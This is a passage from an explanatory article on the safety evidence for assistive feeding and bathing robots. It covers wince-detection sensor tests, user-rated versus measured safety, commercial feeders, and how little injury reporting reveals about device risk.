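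Ten people without disabilities tested the sensor by making nine expressions or head movements on command, 30 times each. Only three of the nine moved the skin under the sensor enough for the researchers to train a classifier.

| Tester | Winces detected | Other actions mistaken for winces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 30 (70%) | 8% |
| 9 | 29 of 30 (97%) | 12% |
| 10 | 30 of 30 (100%) | 5% |

Combining the three people's data gave 81% and 9%. These figures exclude the seven people for whom the device did not work. If it had missed all of those seven people's winces, the overall detection rate would have been 80 of 300, or 27%. Expressions of joy and disgust caused the most false alarms, which is a problem for a feeding robot because people make both at meals.

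In a second test, four people scraped tape off their faces by rubbing against a tool the PR2 held still. The rubbing caused no false alarms. Each person then winced once, and the device detected two of the four winces. The software misclassified the movement from one of the missed winces, and the other produced too little movement to register. This result is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 7% to 93%, because there were only four winces.

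The device does not work for people whose skin moves too little under the sensor, which was most of those who tried it, or for people who cannot control the muscles around their eyes. Someone with no feeling in the arm would have no reason to wince if a washcloth injured it. The first version did not fit over ordinary glasses. The team designed another that does, but the published tests used the first.

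The Wouse is also limited by its speed. In the earlier example of a spoon moving at 5 cm/s into a soft cheek, the force rises by 50 N each second. If the Wouse took the full 250 milliseconds to recognise the wince, the force would rise by 12.5 N in that time, on top of any increase while the person reacted. The device could therefore stop a painful press only after it had started. Its makers suggest adding a gentler stop that keeps the motors powered, so that users would be willing to trigger it as soon as something began to look wrong.

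### Feeling safe and being safe

Most user studies ask people whether they felt safe, and the answers are usually favourable. Five of the six people who ate in Nanavati and colleagues' first study agreed that they were confident they would stay safe. The 11 participants in *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) rated its force-sensitive robot higher for safety and comfort than the other robotic methods that placed food inside the mouth.

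These answers matter because someone who feels unsafe will stop using the robot or tense up when it approaches. But participants rate the whole situation, including the people in the room. In the campus meals, one researcher ate with the user, another took notes and a third watched the software, ready to shut it down. The ratings can't show how safe the same users would feel, or would be, alone with the robot.

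Measuring safety requires force or pressure readings, or a skin examination afterwards. Few studies of feeding and bathing publish such data. Mulkana and colleagues recorded forces during their handovers, but on the palms of healthy people.

Ratings and measurements can easily disagree for a person with no feeling in the forearm. If the springs in a washing tool jammed and the edge of its plate pressed into the skin, the person could still rate the wash 5 out of 5, while a pressure sensor or a look at the skin would reveal the injury. RABBIT's force adjustment would also fail, because it depends on the person noticing discomfort.

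A user can also be right to fear a robot that stays within its limits. Ko did not want the fork near his eyes, although the robot was set to stop at 1 N. A force of 1 N through four fork tines with a total area of 0.02 cm², as in the earlier example, produces 50 N/cm². That is more than twice the pressure at which most of the young men in the clamping study felt pain on the jaw muscle, and no table gives a safe value for an eye.

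### What people can buy

The two feeding robots still on sale are much simpler than the research systems. Nanavati and colleagues list Obi at $8,625 and Neater Eater at $6,500, against about $50,000 for their own robot. Both products stand on a table and let the user stop and restart them. According to the same comparison, Obi can detect a collision but Neater Eater can't. Neither detects the user's face, so neither can detect that a person has turned away, which is the first thing a monitor for a moving spoon would need to do.

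The simplicity of commercial feeders has safety benefits. The spoon always stops in the same place, so the user can learn where it will be and decide when to lean in. But Nanavati and colleagues suggest that these fixed movements also led to dropped food and neck strain. A collision detector would not register neck strain, because the strain builds up over many meals in which the robot works as intended.

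One participant in FEAST's interviews had used a Winsford Feeder, a mechanical device from the same early generation, for more than 20 years, until their second one broke. No research robot has been used for nearly that long.

The bathing robots described here are all research prototypes. The PR2 was never a realistic product for scratching because, as Robohub's *robots for humanity inspires* points out, few people could keep a large $400,000 machine at home for that purpose. General household robots would not fill the gap in the evidence by doing chores, since a robot can fold laundry for years without producing any data on how hard it would press on a person's skin.

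### Accident reports and recalls

In the United States, the FDA keeps a public database, MAUDE, of reported deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Manufacturers, hospitals and nursing homes have to report certain events. Reporting is voluntary for patients and family caregivers, so problems may go unreported when people use feeding robots at home, as many do. University researchers normally report injuries in their studies to an ethics board, and those injuries may never reach the database. Recalls come later than injury reports, after someone has traced a problem to the product.

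A lack of injury reports is weak evidence that any device is safe, especially a caregiving robot. Users who cannot speak or cannot feel the injury may be unable to complain. A caregiver may blame a burnt tongue on hot food rather than on the robot that served it, or may not connect a bruise with that morning's wash. Manufacturers also may not have to report minor injuries.

If a device causes 100 minor injuries a year and each has a 2% chance of reaching the database, the chance that none reaches it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 20 injuries a year, that chance is 67%.

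Injury reports are also hard to interpret without the number of times people used the device. Five injuries in a thousand meals would be alarming, but five in ten million might be better than human caregivers achieve. A manufacturer could provide this number by having each robot count the bites it serves. The robot could also ask after every meal whether anything hurt, and a caregiver could check the mouth or skin of users who can't tell.

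A study of a feeding robot needs about 30,000 bites without an injury to show, at the 95% confidence level, that fewer than one bite in 10,000 causes an injury. At 90 bites a day, one user would take 11 months to eat that many, and 30 users would take 11 days. The result would apply only to people like those users, so a trial with 30 people who can lean forward and speak would not show how often the robot injures someone who can do neither.
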